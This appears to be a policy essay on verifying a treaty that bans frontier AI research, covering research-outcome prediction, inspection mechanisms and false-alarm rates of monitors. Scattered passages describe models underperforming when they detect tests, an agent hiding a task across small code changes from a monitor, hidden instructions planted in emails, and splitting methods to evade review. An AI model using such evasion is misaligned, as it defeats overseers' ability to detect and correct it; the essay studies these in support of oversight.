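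This is weaker evidence than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would have agreed about 62 percent of the time, mostly on rejections. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right about which papers would matter. Leike himself warns that material designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate. For example, an AI could plant a hidden flaw in a model just by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it.

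### When nobody supplies a proof

Alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the usual examples of checking being easier than generating come from problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but Turing proved that no checker can determine, for every program, whether it stops. The writer can choose an easy case, while the checker has to handle any program, including those designed to be confusing.

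One reply to his post is that the writer should attach a proof that the program stops. The checker can then reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato mathematically study a similar distinction between finding true statements about a program and checking supplied ones.

Asking for a proof works well with a contractor who wants to get paid, but an evader has no reason to prove that a method is dangerous. In the example of the two networks, a prover who wanted to hide the difference could give wrong answers. The verifier would learn nothing from them, because a prover facing identical networks would also get some answers wrong. Interactive proofs therefore don't help an inspector whose only source of information is the evader.

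A colleague of the evader, a rival company or an AI reviewer might supply the argument instead. Another participant in the discussion points out that it is hard to tell whether software has a security flaw, but usually easy to check a correct claim that it has one. Similarly, a few strong researchers could search for dangerous work and explain what they found to ordinary inspectors. Fewer people would then need research ability, though some still would. This would work less well than it does for software, because an expert can prove that a security flaw exists by using it to break in, while the only conclusive proof that a method leads to AGI would be an AGI built with it.

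Wentworth's critics also note that catching a meaningful share of bad work is often enough. He replies that reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. This repeats the disagreement over premise 1 about whether a monitor must catch every route to AGI or only make violations risky.

### How well people and models predict research results

Several experiments have measured how well people and AI models can predict which ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from published AI papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. They removed the results and asked which method had done better on most of the paper's tests. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method appeared after the training cutoff of their main model,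 OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 got about 52 percent right. After Wen and colleagues trained it further on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers, it got 77 percent. They then recruited 25 researchers, five for each topic, to judge 45 pairs about language processing. Most of the researchers had published on their topic. The majority vote of each group of five was right for 22 pairs in total (48.9 percent), while the AI system was right for 29 (64.4 percent).

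A difference of seven pairs is too small to establish that the system is better than experts. The researchers' low score is more informative, because they do AI research and still did no better than chance. Each researcher agreed with the majority of their group 75 percent of the time, but five people tossing coins would have agreed with their majority about 69 percent of the time. Being able to do research apparently doesn't make people good at predicting its results, at least when they have only a summary and nine minutes.

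The system also correctly predicted the results of 21 of 33 comparisons involving new, unpublished ideas. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. In BrainBench (2024), an earlier and easier neuroscience test, models and experts had to tell a paper's real abstract from a copy with altered results. Wen and colleagues note that even a small model could get more than 80 percent right after some training.

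In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) repeated the approach with 11,488 pairs from public rankings of AI methods. They trained a model with only 8 billion weights, which got 77.1 percent right on language-processing ideas, against 61.1 percent for the far more capable GPT-5. Both studies showed the models every pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25 percent, so even GPT-5's result is well above chance.

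These results count against premise 2 for research in a familiar field. A small model that couldn't do frontier research judged ideas better than a much stronger one because it had been trained on thousands of earlier results. But on pairs of ideas from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, every model got fewer than half right. Some of those pairs were near ties, which may explain part of the drop. A reviewer looking for an unfamiliar route to AGI would probably face a similar problem.

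Some of the small models also gave poor reasons for good guesses. One often chose an idea because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. An inspector could use such a model to decide what to read first, but its output would hardly justify shutting down a laboratory.

Newer models can also predict how much difference an idea will make, though not very well. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on 288 changes that AI models had proposed and made to programs for eight small machine-learning tasks. The five models predicted the new scores from the code. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would get better or worse 82 percent of the time. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in how much the scores changed.

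All five models underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. A monitor with this weakness would be most likely to underrate the rare ideas it most needs to catch.

The experiment also gives more evidence that doing research and predicting its results are different skills. When Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, for ideas that would improve a program, only 62 percent of them did. When they asked it for ideas that would make a program worse, it suggested a stronger penalty on complexity in a program that identifies dog breeds. Opus 5.5 also expected this change to make the program worse, but the program got much better.

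Inspectors who can watch a training run as well as read its code have more evidence to work with. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave models the settings, code and first fifth of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. In a separate set of runs, a change in the code took effect only after the part the models saw. Given a description of the change, the two strongest models correctly ranked the results in all 36 pairs. However, neither the AI models nor simpler forecasting methods could reliably tell in advance which runs would fail, and all of them did much worse when a run's records were sparse. Inspectors could expect good records from a cooperative company, but not from one trying to evade them.

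Human experts may still be better than models at knowing when they can't predict a result. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models and scientists to predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models got 14 to 26 percent right and the scientists about 20 percent. The scientists got about 5 percent right when they considered a result impossible to predict and about 80 percent right when they considered it predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent however confident they were. The test did not cover AI research, and it used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may judge their limits better. This matters for a monitor because a reviewer who can recognize a hard case can pass it to somebody else or refuse permission.

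None of these experiments tested deliberate disguise. Wen and colleagues found that superficial features, such as the names of famous laboratories added to losing ideas, mostly did not mislead their system. But they did not test it against ideas rewritten repeatedly until one got past it. Bansal and colleagues came closest to testing deception. For half of their ideas, they asked for changes that would probably fail but read like sincere proposals. However, the models making the predictions still saw the real code, and the instructions ruled out sabotage. Someone evading a monitor would instead try to make a powerful method look dull, perhaps by splitting it among several projects or presenting it as work on medical images.

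The experiments also tested an easier task than a monitor would face. Knowing which of two methods will score higher on an existing test gives little indication of what either could become five years later.

### The transformer paper in June 2017

The transformer shows how hard that longer prediction is. *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper about machine translation by eight researchers at Google, introduced it in June 2017. Most earlier systems processed a sentence one word at a time, while the transformer compares all the words with one another at once, so chips can do much more of the training in parallel. The largest version took three and a half days to train on eight chips and translated English into German better than any earlier system.

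A monitor that only counted computation would have missed the original transformer, because training it took about 2.3 × 10^19 operations, less than 1/400 of the amount at which the MIRI treaty would require approval. A list of known dangerous methods wouldn't have helped either. Translation researchers had used attention, the transformer's main component, since 2014, and nobody had reason to list it as dangerous.

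Noticing that the method was new would have been easy. The paper announced a new network design that gave better results for less computation, and a graduate student in machine translation could have understood it. To see that it was also a step toward AGI, a reader would have needed to know several things that researchers found out only later:

| What the reader would have needed to know | When the evidence appeared |
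| --- | --- |
| Training a transformer to predict ordinary text prepares it for many other tasks. | June 2018, with OpenAI's first GPT model |
| Its performance improves in a regular way as the model, the data and the computation grow. | January 2020, in OpenAI's study of scaling |
| A large enough model can do new tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions. | May 2020, with GPT-3 |

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) named images, audio and video as next steps. The paper was itself frontier research, so the ability to do such research was not enough to foresee GPT-3. A far more intelligent reader might have guessed more, but would still have needed large experiments to be sure. Training GPT-3 took about 14,000 times as much computation as training the largest model in the 2017 paper.

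An inspectorate would have the same difficulty with new methods. Scher cites industry reports that many ideas work well in small experiments but poorly in large ones, and research showing that the benefit of several important innovations depends on the scale of training. Even brilliant inspectors might therefore be unable to tell whether a method was dangerous just by reading about it, and might have to run the experiments that the treaty prohibits.

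If inspectors in 2017 had flagged every new network design or training method that beat earlier results, they would have caught the transformer. They would also have caught a translation system that Facebook published a month earlier. It too abandoned word-by-word processing and ran faster than its predecessors, but the transformer soon replaced it. Capsule networks, a design for recognizing images that attracted great interest that autumn, have had little influence on today's leading models. Google's mixture-of-experts method, which uses only part of a network for each word, became important, and DeepSeek-R1 uses a version of it.

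NeurIPS alone accepted about 680 papers that year. If one in five proposed a better design or training method, the rule would have flagged about 135 of them. One in five is a guess, but the total flagged across all conferences and company laboratories would almost certainly have been in the hundreds.

The rule might still have missed an important paper. Also in June 2017, Leike and others published a way of training AI by asking people which of two behaviors they preferred. It was safety research, and Leike recalls thinking it reasonably likely that the method wouldn't work. OpenAI later used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. By his account, the method raised people's ratings of the model's answers as much as making the model more than a hundred times larger would have. A reviewer in 2017 could easily have approved the paper as harmless or even beneficial.

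### Forbidding whatever is new

If nobody can predict where new ideas will lead, a treaty could forbid all new methods within a defined area, much as the MIRI treaty's allowlist would for medium-sized training runs. A reviewer would then only have to decide whether a method is new and falls within the area. American law already does something similar for nuclear weapons. As Scher notes, the Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design secret by default, a principle known as "born secret".

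Scher proposes a version of this for training runs on monitored chips. Reviewers would check that every algorithm in the run was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Checking whether an algorithm is already known mostly requires knowing the literature and reading code carefully. Judging whether it is irrelevant still requires some foresight, because a reviewer in 2017 might well have dismissed the transformer, which was introduced as a translation method.

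Deciding which research to restrict is the hardest part of writing the rule. A rule covering only new ways to train general-purpose language models would let most AI research continue, but it would have missed the transformer, since hardly anyone was building such models in 2017. A rule covering all new learning algorithms would have caught the transformer, but it would also have stopped much of the research on speech recognition, medical images and weather forecasting. Scher lists damage to permitted research among the risks of badly designed restrictions.

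A broad rule could also stop the alignment research that the ban is supposed to allow time for. Leike's method of learning from human preferences was both a safety technique and a new training algorithm. To stop companies from using it to build much more useful models, an inspectorate would have had to forbid a useful safety tool.

The treaty would also have to define "new". The transformer combined attention with other components that researchers had already published, so a rule that approved components one by one would have let it through. A safer list would specify complete training methods and how much a developer may change them. Developers would need permission for many small improvements, and they would sometimes disagree with inspectors about whether a change was large enough to require it.

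Inspectors could grant exceptions to researchers who show that their work is harmless. Applicants would then have a reason to supply the kind of argument that an evader would otherwise withhold. Some evaders would submit false arguments, but inspectors could refuse any application that didn't convince them. Similarly, many websites let users write in a simple formatting language but not in full web code, because the owners can't easily check whether arbitrary code is harmful.

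Such a rule greatly weakens premise 2 for the work that inspectors see, and reviewers can make up for limited foresight by refusing more applications. The inspectorate would still need some first-rate researchers to set the boundary, look for disguised methods and decide which exceptions are safe.

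## How restrictions on research could be verified

A rule against new methods works only if inspectors can see the research it covers. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help and groups them by target: covert projects, organizations that have declared themselves to inspectors, monitored chips, and the spread of dangerous models and methods. A few prevent violations rather than detect them. The columns below also sort the mechanisms, roughly, by who or what would mainly carry them out.

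| Target | Mainly people | Mainly narrow tools | A broadly capable AI, or very many experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covert projects | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; searches for unknown ones; interviews; search warrants; sting operations; orders from leaders to comply | Lie detectors | – |
| Declared organizations | Resident auditors; signed statements from employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; training for researchers; record-keeping; checks at chip factories | Software that monitors employees; secure workplaces; controls on chip-design software; tests for unexplained gains in AI ability | Review of all code |
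| Monitored chips | – | Checks on training data; classification of chip activity; allowlists of models | Review of training methods; review of what people use models for |
| Spread of models and methods | Protection of model weights; protection of algorithms and data | Limits on training AI that can do AI research | – |

By this count, sixteen of the mechanisms would rely mainly on people and nine on narrow tools. Only three need a broadly capable AI or a huge staff of experts, but Scher considers all three especially useful.

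### Finding covert projects

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way of finding covert projects. A whistleblower already understands the work, so the inspectorate needs much less research ability. The MIRI treaty, drafted by Scher and colleagues, would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that forbids such reports, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Governments could also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial violations 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

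A government that runs or protects a covert project might block its employees' messages or punish the senders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that foreign inspectors meet every employee for the same length of time, so that the length of a visit doesn't reveal who talked. The two governments could agree beforehand on what employees may disclose, such as a general description of a violation but no code or model weights. This would work for a known company, but the staff of a secret laboratory would not be on the inspectors' list.

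Intelligence agencies would therefore have to look for the laboratory. They could follow known researchers, intercept messages, recruit informants, and watch for unusual hiring or chip rentals. They could also pose as a covert project and see who offers to join it or rent it chips. Some rule-breakers would be easier to find because they believe in their work and publish it.

If the agencies found a suspicious site, the treaty's Executive Council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would have to decide by consensus, so while the United States and China were its only members, either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Scher's later work points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a country has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. No country has ever requested one, so that rule is untested.

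### How many people and chips the research needs

The number of people worth watching is fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that it is in the tens of thousands. They counted 2,708 contributors named in the reports on six leading models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and raised the total to about 5,000 to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. Perhaps a few hundred of these people are critical to frontier development. By contrast, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

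Interviewing 50,000 researchers a year is feasible. It would take 250 pairs of interviewers, with each pair seeing one researcher a day for 200 working days. The interviewers would need to know enough about AI to notice an evasive answer, but they would mostly need a detective's skills.

Most researchers would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses informally that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, depending on how credible the enforcement was. But a state could recruit some of the best researchers and protect them from prosecution, so a strong team of fifty might survive even if 99 percent of the effort disappeared.

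A small team also needs few chips to invent something useful. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) used the original papers to estimate how much computing it took to develop 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that about half needed fewer than eight H100s, and that a limit of around 10^21 operations would still have allowed about half. Eight H100s at half speed could do that much computing in three days. The MIRI treaty lets anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring, so legal hardware could run many forbidden experiments.

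These requirements are growing. Among innovations that took more than negligible computation, total computation rose about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity rose about 2.1-fold. If the trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would need around 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide. However, Barnett counted only published successes, so his totals leave out failed experiments and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. They also exclude everything after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully, so they might need less than his figures indicate.

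Using an invention is different from making it. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing individual improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

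They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that read text one word at a time. A transformer needed about 8 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers had cut the computation needed by a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data cut it by another factor of 3.7, also mainly in large runs. The two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

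This is a long extrapolation, because none of the models in the experiments had more than 30 million weights. It also stops in 2023, before companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. If it is roughly right, a small covert team could invent an important method without finding out how important it was. The transformer's inventors needed only one eight-chip machine, but a team confined to such a machine would have gained little from the method.

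Efficient training methods can still make hardware limits less effective. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model after about 2.8 million chip-hours of training, compared with 31 million for Llama. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. Even if it is accurate, the same run would have taken about twenty years on sixteen chips, so a covert team would have needed a much larger cluster.

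### Watching declared organizations

Companies such as OpenAI would still employ people who know how to build better models, so Scher's AI code reviewer could read the companies' experiment logs and internal documents as well as their code. If it found a new training algorithm in a program, it would send the inspectors a short report without revealing the rest of the code.

A narrow program could search for known patterns, but a programmer can write the same method in many ways. Human experts could recognize more of them, but Anthropic's experience suggests they wouldn't have time to read everything. Human review has become the bottleneck there as the company's AI model, Claude, writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An inspectorate that relied only on human readers would have the same problem at every company it monitored. A broadly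 capable AI is therefore close to a practical necessity for this job, though 2026-level models may be good enough. Whether inspectors could trust such a reviewer is a separate problem.

The inspectors would also have to make sure that the AI saw all the code. Companies could keep a signed record of every version of their software, which would make later changes easy to detect, but an employee might still write forbidden code on a private laptop. Resident auditors could help, because someone who works in the building every day may notice a team whose members won't say what they are doing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the treaty would similarly place American and Chinese auditors in selected AI organizations.

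Several of the other checks require few resources. Five or more employees from different departments could regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research was going on. In an ordinary company, each signature adds a person who might go to prison for lying, though a determined state would just order them to sign. Companies could also register their research plans in advance, which would make it hard for a scientist to claim that an unregistered experiment was an accident.

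Inspectors can also test the company's models. If a ban on training and research is working, the models should stop improving, and an unexplained gain would be a reason to investigate. Inspectors don't need to know which method caused the gain. The test fails if the company hides its better model. Even a model it hands over may perform below its full ability, because recent models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

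### Training and model use on monitored chips

A covert team that invented a method on a few hidden chips would want a large cluster to exploit it, and inspectors would know about most large clusters. Scher's proposed review of monitored training runs for new methods could stop the team from using the method on those clusters. This is probably the best use of Gundlach and colleagues' finding, because inspectors don't have to catch every experiment if the most valuable methods work well only in large runs that they can see. The review can't stop a state from using the method in a secret data center, and it would be much less useful against a method that worked well on a few chips.

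Checking the training data is harder. Better data can improve a model just as a better algorithm can, and inspectors may struggle to define which improvements the rules forbid. They could, for example, limit the share of AI-written text and use a narrow program to detect it. But they would first need a reliable way to prove which data the company had used.

Inspectors also need to know what people use existing models for, because a capable model can help invent the next one. Software could read the requests, the answers and the model's use of other programs, and flag anything that looked like forbidden research. AI companies already screen for requests for help with biological weapons, so adding another forbidden subject would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign government that the screening covers every request would be much harder. A user might also break the research into innocent-looking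 pieces, and the software would need a broad understanding of AI research to recognize that they belong together.

The alternative is to let chips run only models that can't do such research. Governments could set a maximum score on tests of AI research and require that code make up no more than 5 percent of a new model's training data. Simple software could check the share of code, but the test scores are less reliable, because a low score doesn't prove that nobody could get better work out of the model later. People have also repeatedly broken the copy protection on films and music, and they might do the same to technical restrictions on what a chip may run.

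Finally, governments could try to stop existing models and methods from spreading. Security engineers would do most of this work. A covert project that had to rely on published methods would start further behind, but governments still wouldn't know whether it had since caught up. Scher doubts that companies' security would withstand a serious attack by a state. Algorithms are even harder to protect than weights, since a researcher can remember an idea and take it elsewhere.

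### When AI does the research

Most of these methods work better while research depends on a small pool of experts. Experts have to live somewhere, earn money and talk to colleagues, and any of them may decide to report a project. Once an AI can do their work, a covert project needs mainly chips and a copy of the model. Small models may even run on consumer hardware. Scher's guess that effort would fall to 1 to 10 percent also relies on deterring people with threats such as prison, which don't deter an AI.

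The effect on whistleblowing can be large. Suppose each member of a covert project has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* members, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98^*n*.

If each person independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 87 percent for a hundred people, but only 18 percent for ten. The 2 percent is arbitrary, but for any small figure, replacing most of the staff with AI makes a leak much less likely. A smaller staff is also easier to vet. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more.

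Automating research makes one part of verification easier. People have good reasons to object to inspectors reading all their messages. Recording everything a research AI writes would raise fewer legal and moral objections, but inspectors can do this only on chips they know about. As research depends less on people, verification therefore depends more on finding hidden chips.

AI companies are automating their research quickly, by their own measures. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. IFP, an American policy institute, cites an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which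 Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar time. IFP also cites a simple forecast by the research organization METR that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032.

These figures are limited evidence of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents still needed human help in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. The share of code that an AI writes is even weaker evidence. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55 percent as long as before, so the researcher works only about 1.8 times faster.

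It is also unclear whether automation has sped up AI progress as a whole. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests showed abilities growing faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes more direct measures, including how researchers spend their time, how much companies spend on equipment compared with labor, and how often AI systems try to subvert the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported several measures of its own but has not proposed a level at which any of them should trigger limits.

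Treaty negotiators would need to know how small a human team could be and still make important progress with the best available models, which none of these figures shows directly. In 2026, people still choose the research priorities, and many of the longer tasks would fail without their help, so monitoring people is still useful. Governments should not assume that this monitoring will be nearly as useful by the time they sign a treaty.

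### Making the research public

Plan A is meant to solve the problem by opening up research instead of restricting it, an approach the *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls total research transparency. Companies would develop new models only in special data centers, and nearly all of their code, algorithms and experimental results would be public. Model weights and some training data would stay secret. Members of the public could rent computing time in these data centers, run their own experiments on unfinished models, or ask an AI to search the internal records and write a report.

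A company that wanted to break the rules would then have to deceive thousands of outsiders, including its competitors, without knowing which records they would examine or how. It would also have less reason to try, because its rivals could copy any forbidden method as soon as it worked.

Planned Obsolescence describes from experience how much harder the work is without such openness. The author works for METR, which questioned AI companies in 2026 about the risk of losing control of their models. METR had to decide in advance what to ask and justify each question, and the companies' lawyers and press officers checked the answers. A friend of the author compared this to inspecting a building's security without the plans, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. If everyone could see the research, outsiders could notice dangers they hadn't thought to ask about.

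Making research transparent so that others can verify it also lets covert projects see it. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to them under total transparency. If researchers and auditors worked inside a security boundary and published only edited reports, the estimate is 47 percent, mainly because people would carry ideas out with them. It falls to 14 percent if nobody inside may leave or communicate with outsiders. The team says it has no expertise in security. If the figures are even roughly right, they weaken the case for moderate secrecy, which would hide much of the research from the public while nearly half of the progress still leaked to covert projects.

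In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one critic argued that open research would eventually produce an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. He would rather limit advanced research to people with security clearances and make sharing it a serious crime, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant replied that both governments would then know the dangerous algorithm, and each could run it without the other finding out. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from smaller groups, but it wouldn't make the agreement between the two governments stable.

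The plan addresses this by slowing the discovery of new algorithms and getting most of its progress from larger training runs, which are easier to control. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains need scale, a covert project would also gain less from the published methods than the legal companies do. This defense is weakest against the kind of discovery that worries the critic, a method that makes large runs unnecessary and that nobody could withdraw once it was public.

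The MIRI treaty avoids part of this conflict, because it would leave little legal frontier research to publish. It still has to permit some work on alignment and narrow applications, and some of that work could improve general AI. Reviewers could hold back dangerous papers, but then outside experts couldn't check whether the reviewers had judged them correctly.

Total transparency may also be politically infeasible, since companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Planned Obsolescence expects a more limited system in which independent auditors see the research but the public doesn't. Fewer methods would leak, but the auditors would again be a small group, and they would have to work out for themselves where the restrictions might have gaps.

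## False alarms and the work left to human inspectors

An AI that reads all the code at high-risk organizations, as Scher proposes, would read an enormous amount of innocent research for every violation. Suppose these organizations run a million experiments a month, ten of which break the rules. The AI catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of innocent experiments. Each month it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. These figures are invented, but any search for something rare has the same problem.

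### Why most alarms are false

In the classic analysis from computer security, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered software that searches a network's activity records for break-ins. He imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. If the software catches both and wrongly flags one innocent event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 percent of its alarms are real. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than one innocent event in 100,000. At that rate, 58 percent of its alarms would still be real even if it caught only 70 percent of break-ins. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate.

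Axelsson also doubted that people would keep checking alarms that were nearly always false. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in a device once half of its alarms were false, long before the share reached 98 percent.

The calculation is simplest in odds:

odds that an alarm is real = odds before the alarm × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate).

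In the example with a million experiments, the odds that an experiment is a violation are 1 to 100,000 before the alarm. The screen is 900 times as likely to flag a violation as an innocent experiment, so an alarm raises the odds to about 1 to 111. For half the alarms to be real, the screen would have to be 100,000 times as likely to flag a violation.

Existing tools for predicting human behavior fall far short of that. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates a ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a program that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will offend again. At that ratio, about 47 percent of its warnings are correct in Broward County, Florida, where the event it predicts occurred in 17.3 percent of cases. If the event occurred once in 100,000 cases, about one warning in 23,000 would be correct.

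### Adding a second screen

The inspectorate could pass every alarm to a second screen that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent experiments. If the two screens' errors are independent, about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. Nearly half the remaining alarms are real, but one more violation is missed.

Most of this improvement disappears if the reviewers make the same mistakes. Two reviewers built on the same model would probably flag the same innocent experiments. If the second reviewer repeated half of the first one's false alarms, inspectors would receive about 8 true alarms and 500 false ones.

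A second screen also can't recover a violation that the first one missed. The inspectorate could instead raise an alarm whenever either screen flags a violation. Independent screens would then miss only 1 percent of violations, but they would raise about 11,000 false alarms a month. If a disguise that gets past one screen also gets past the other, the inspectorate would get the extra false alarms but catch hardly any more violations.

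Combining detectors can make alarms less reliable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a combination of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector. The combination's false-alarm rate was more than nine times higher, so if 1 percent of images were AI-generated, about 57 percent of the single detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13 percent of the combination's.

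Grouping experiments by project is another way to reduce false alarms. Suppose the million experiments belong to 10,000 projects with 100 experiments each. With one screen and independent errors, about 950 innocent projects would produce at least one false alarm each month, but only one or two would produce three or more. A project responsible for all ten violations would almost certainly produce at least three alarms, so inspectors could catch it by investigating only the few projects that reach that number.

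This works only if violations cluster in a few projects while false alarms are scattered across many. An innocent project that uses an unusual method might set off the screen with every experiment, while an evader could put one violation in each of ten projects. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyzes the same trade-off in the surveillance of people. False alarms fall quickly as more suspicious signs are required to raise an alarm, but the system starts to miss real targets once the requirement exceeds the number of signs they usually show.

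### How many inspectors the alarms would need

Developers of AI misuse monitors face the same limit on human attention. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) assumes that a company has a fixed budget for reviewing false alarms and measures how much misuse a monitor catches within that budget. It allows a monitor to flag up to 10 percent of harmless conversations. That rate may be reasonable for comparing monitors, but an inspectorate that accepted it would have 100,000 false alarms a month.

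Suppose two inspectors each spend ten working days on every alarm, and an inspector works 20 days a month. The inspectorate then needs one full-time inspector for every alarm it receives in a month.

| Screening | Alarms a month, and inspectors needed |
| --- | --- |
| Two screens with independent errors | about 18 |
| Two screens that share half of the first one's false alarms | about 510 |
| One screen with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent | about 1,010 |
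| One screen with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent | about 100,000 |

The IAEA has roughly 2,500 staff, of whom a few hundred are safeguards inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 500 staff. An inspectorate of that size could easily handle the alarms from two independent screens. With only one good screen, the work would require several times as many inspectors as the IAEA has, which governments could afford if they thought the danger was serious.

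It could also manage with far fewer, because most false alarms wouldn't need a full investigation. If specialists spent an hour on each of 1,000 alarms, the work would take about six people a month. These specialists would in effect be the second screen, and they would be the people most likely to stop paying attention, since more than 99 percent of their cases would be innocent. The inspectorate could plant fake violations among the alarms to keep them alert and measure how many they miss. Airports do this by adding pictures of weapons to their screeners' X-ray images.

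Most of the staff would probably do other work. By the earlier estimate, interviewing 50,000 researchers a year would take about 500 people. Two resident auditors at each of 100 organizations and five technicians at each of 100 large data centers would bring the total to about 1,200, or half the staff of the IAEA. The numbers of organizations and data centers are guesses, but even if both were doubled, the inspectorate would still be smaller than the IAEA.

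### What broadly capable reviewers add

People could, in principle, do all the reading themselves. A million experiments would take about 1,600 full-time specialists at 15 minutes per experiment, or more than 6,000 at an hour each. Six thousand is a large share of the tens of thousands of people who understand frontier AI development, and many of them would have to give up research to become inspectors.

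The number of experiments is likely to grow as AI agents run a larger share of them. If it rose to ten million while violations stayed at ten, the same screen would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Axelsson expected a similar problem in computer security, because faster computers would produce more records without attracting proportionately more break-ins.

Automation is therefore almost unavoidable at this volume, but simple software is enough for some rules. A program that checks whether a chip is running an approved model raises very few false alarms, however many chips it checks. The inspectorate needs a more capable reviewer when violations have no fixed pattern, as with new training methods.

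Experiments on misuse monitors suggest what such a reviewer could add. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitoring arrangements on about 6,200 records of AI agents at work. In some records, the user had split a harmful task into requests that each looked innocent, so a filter that reads one request at a time would miss the harm. In others, somebody had hidden a harmful instruction in an email or other document that the agent read.

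Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on the split tasks and 0.99 on the hidden instructions. The score is the chance that a monitor rates a harmful record as more suspicious than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Monitors that judged only the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on the hidden instructions. Some ready-made safety classifiers had no category for this kind of attack.

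Scher's code reviewer would face a similar problem if a researcher spread a forbidden method over many small changes to a program. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent hid a task this way. Only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught the agent. Giving the monitor more of the program's history did not solve the problem.

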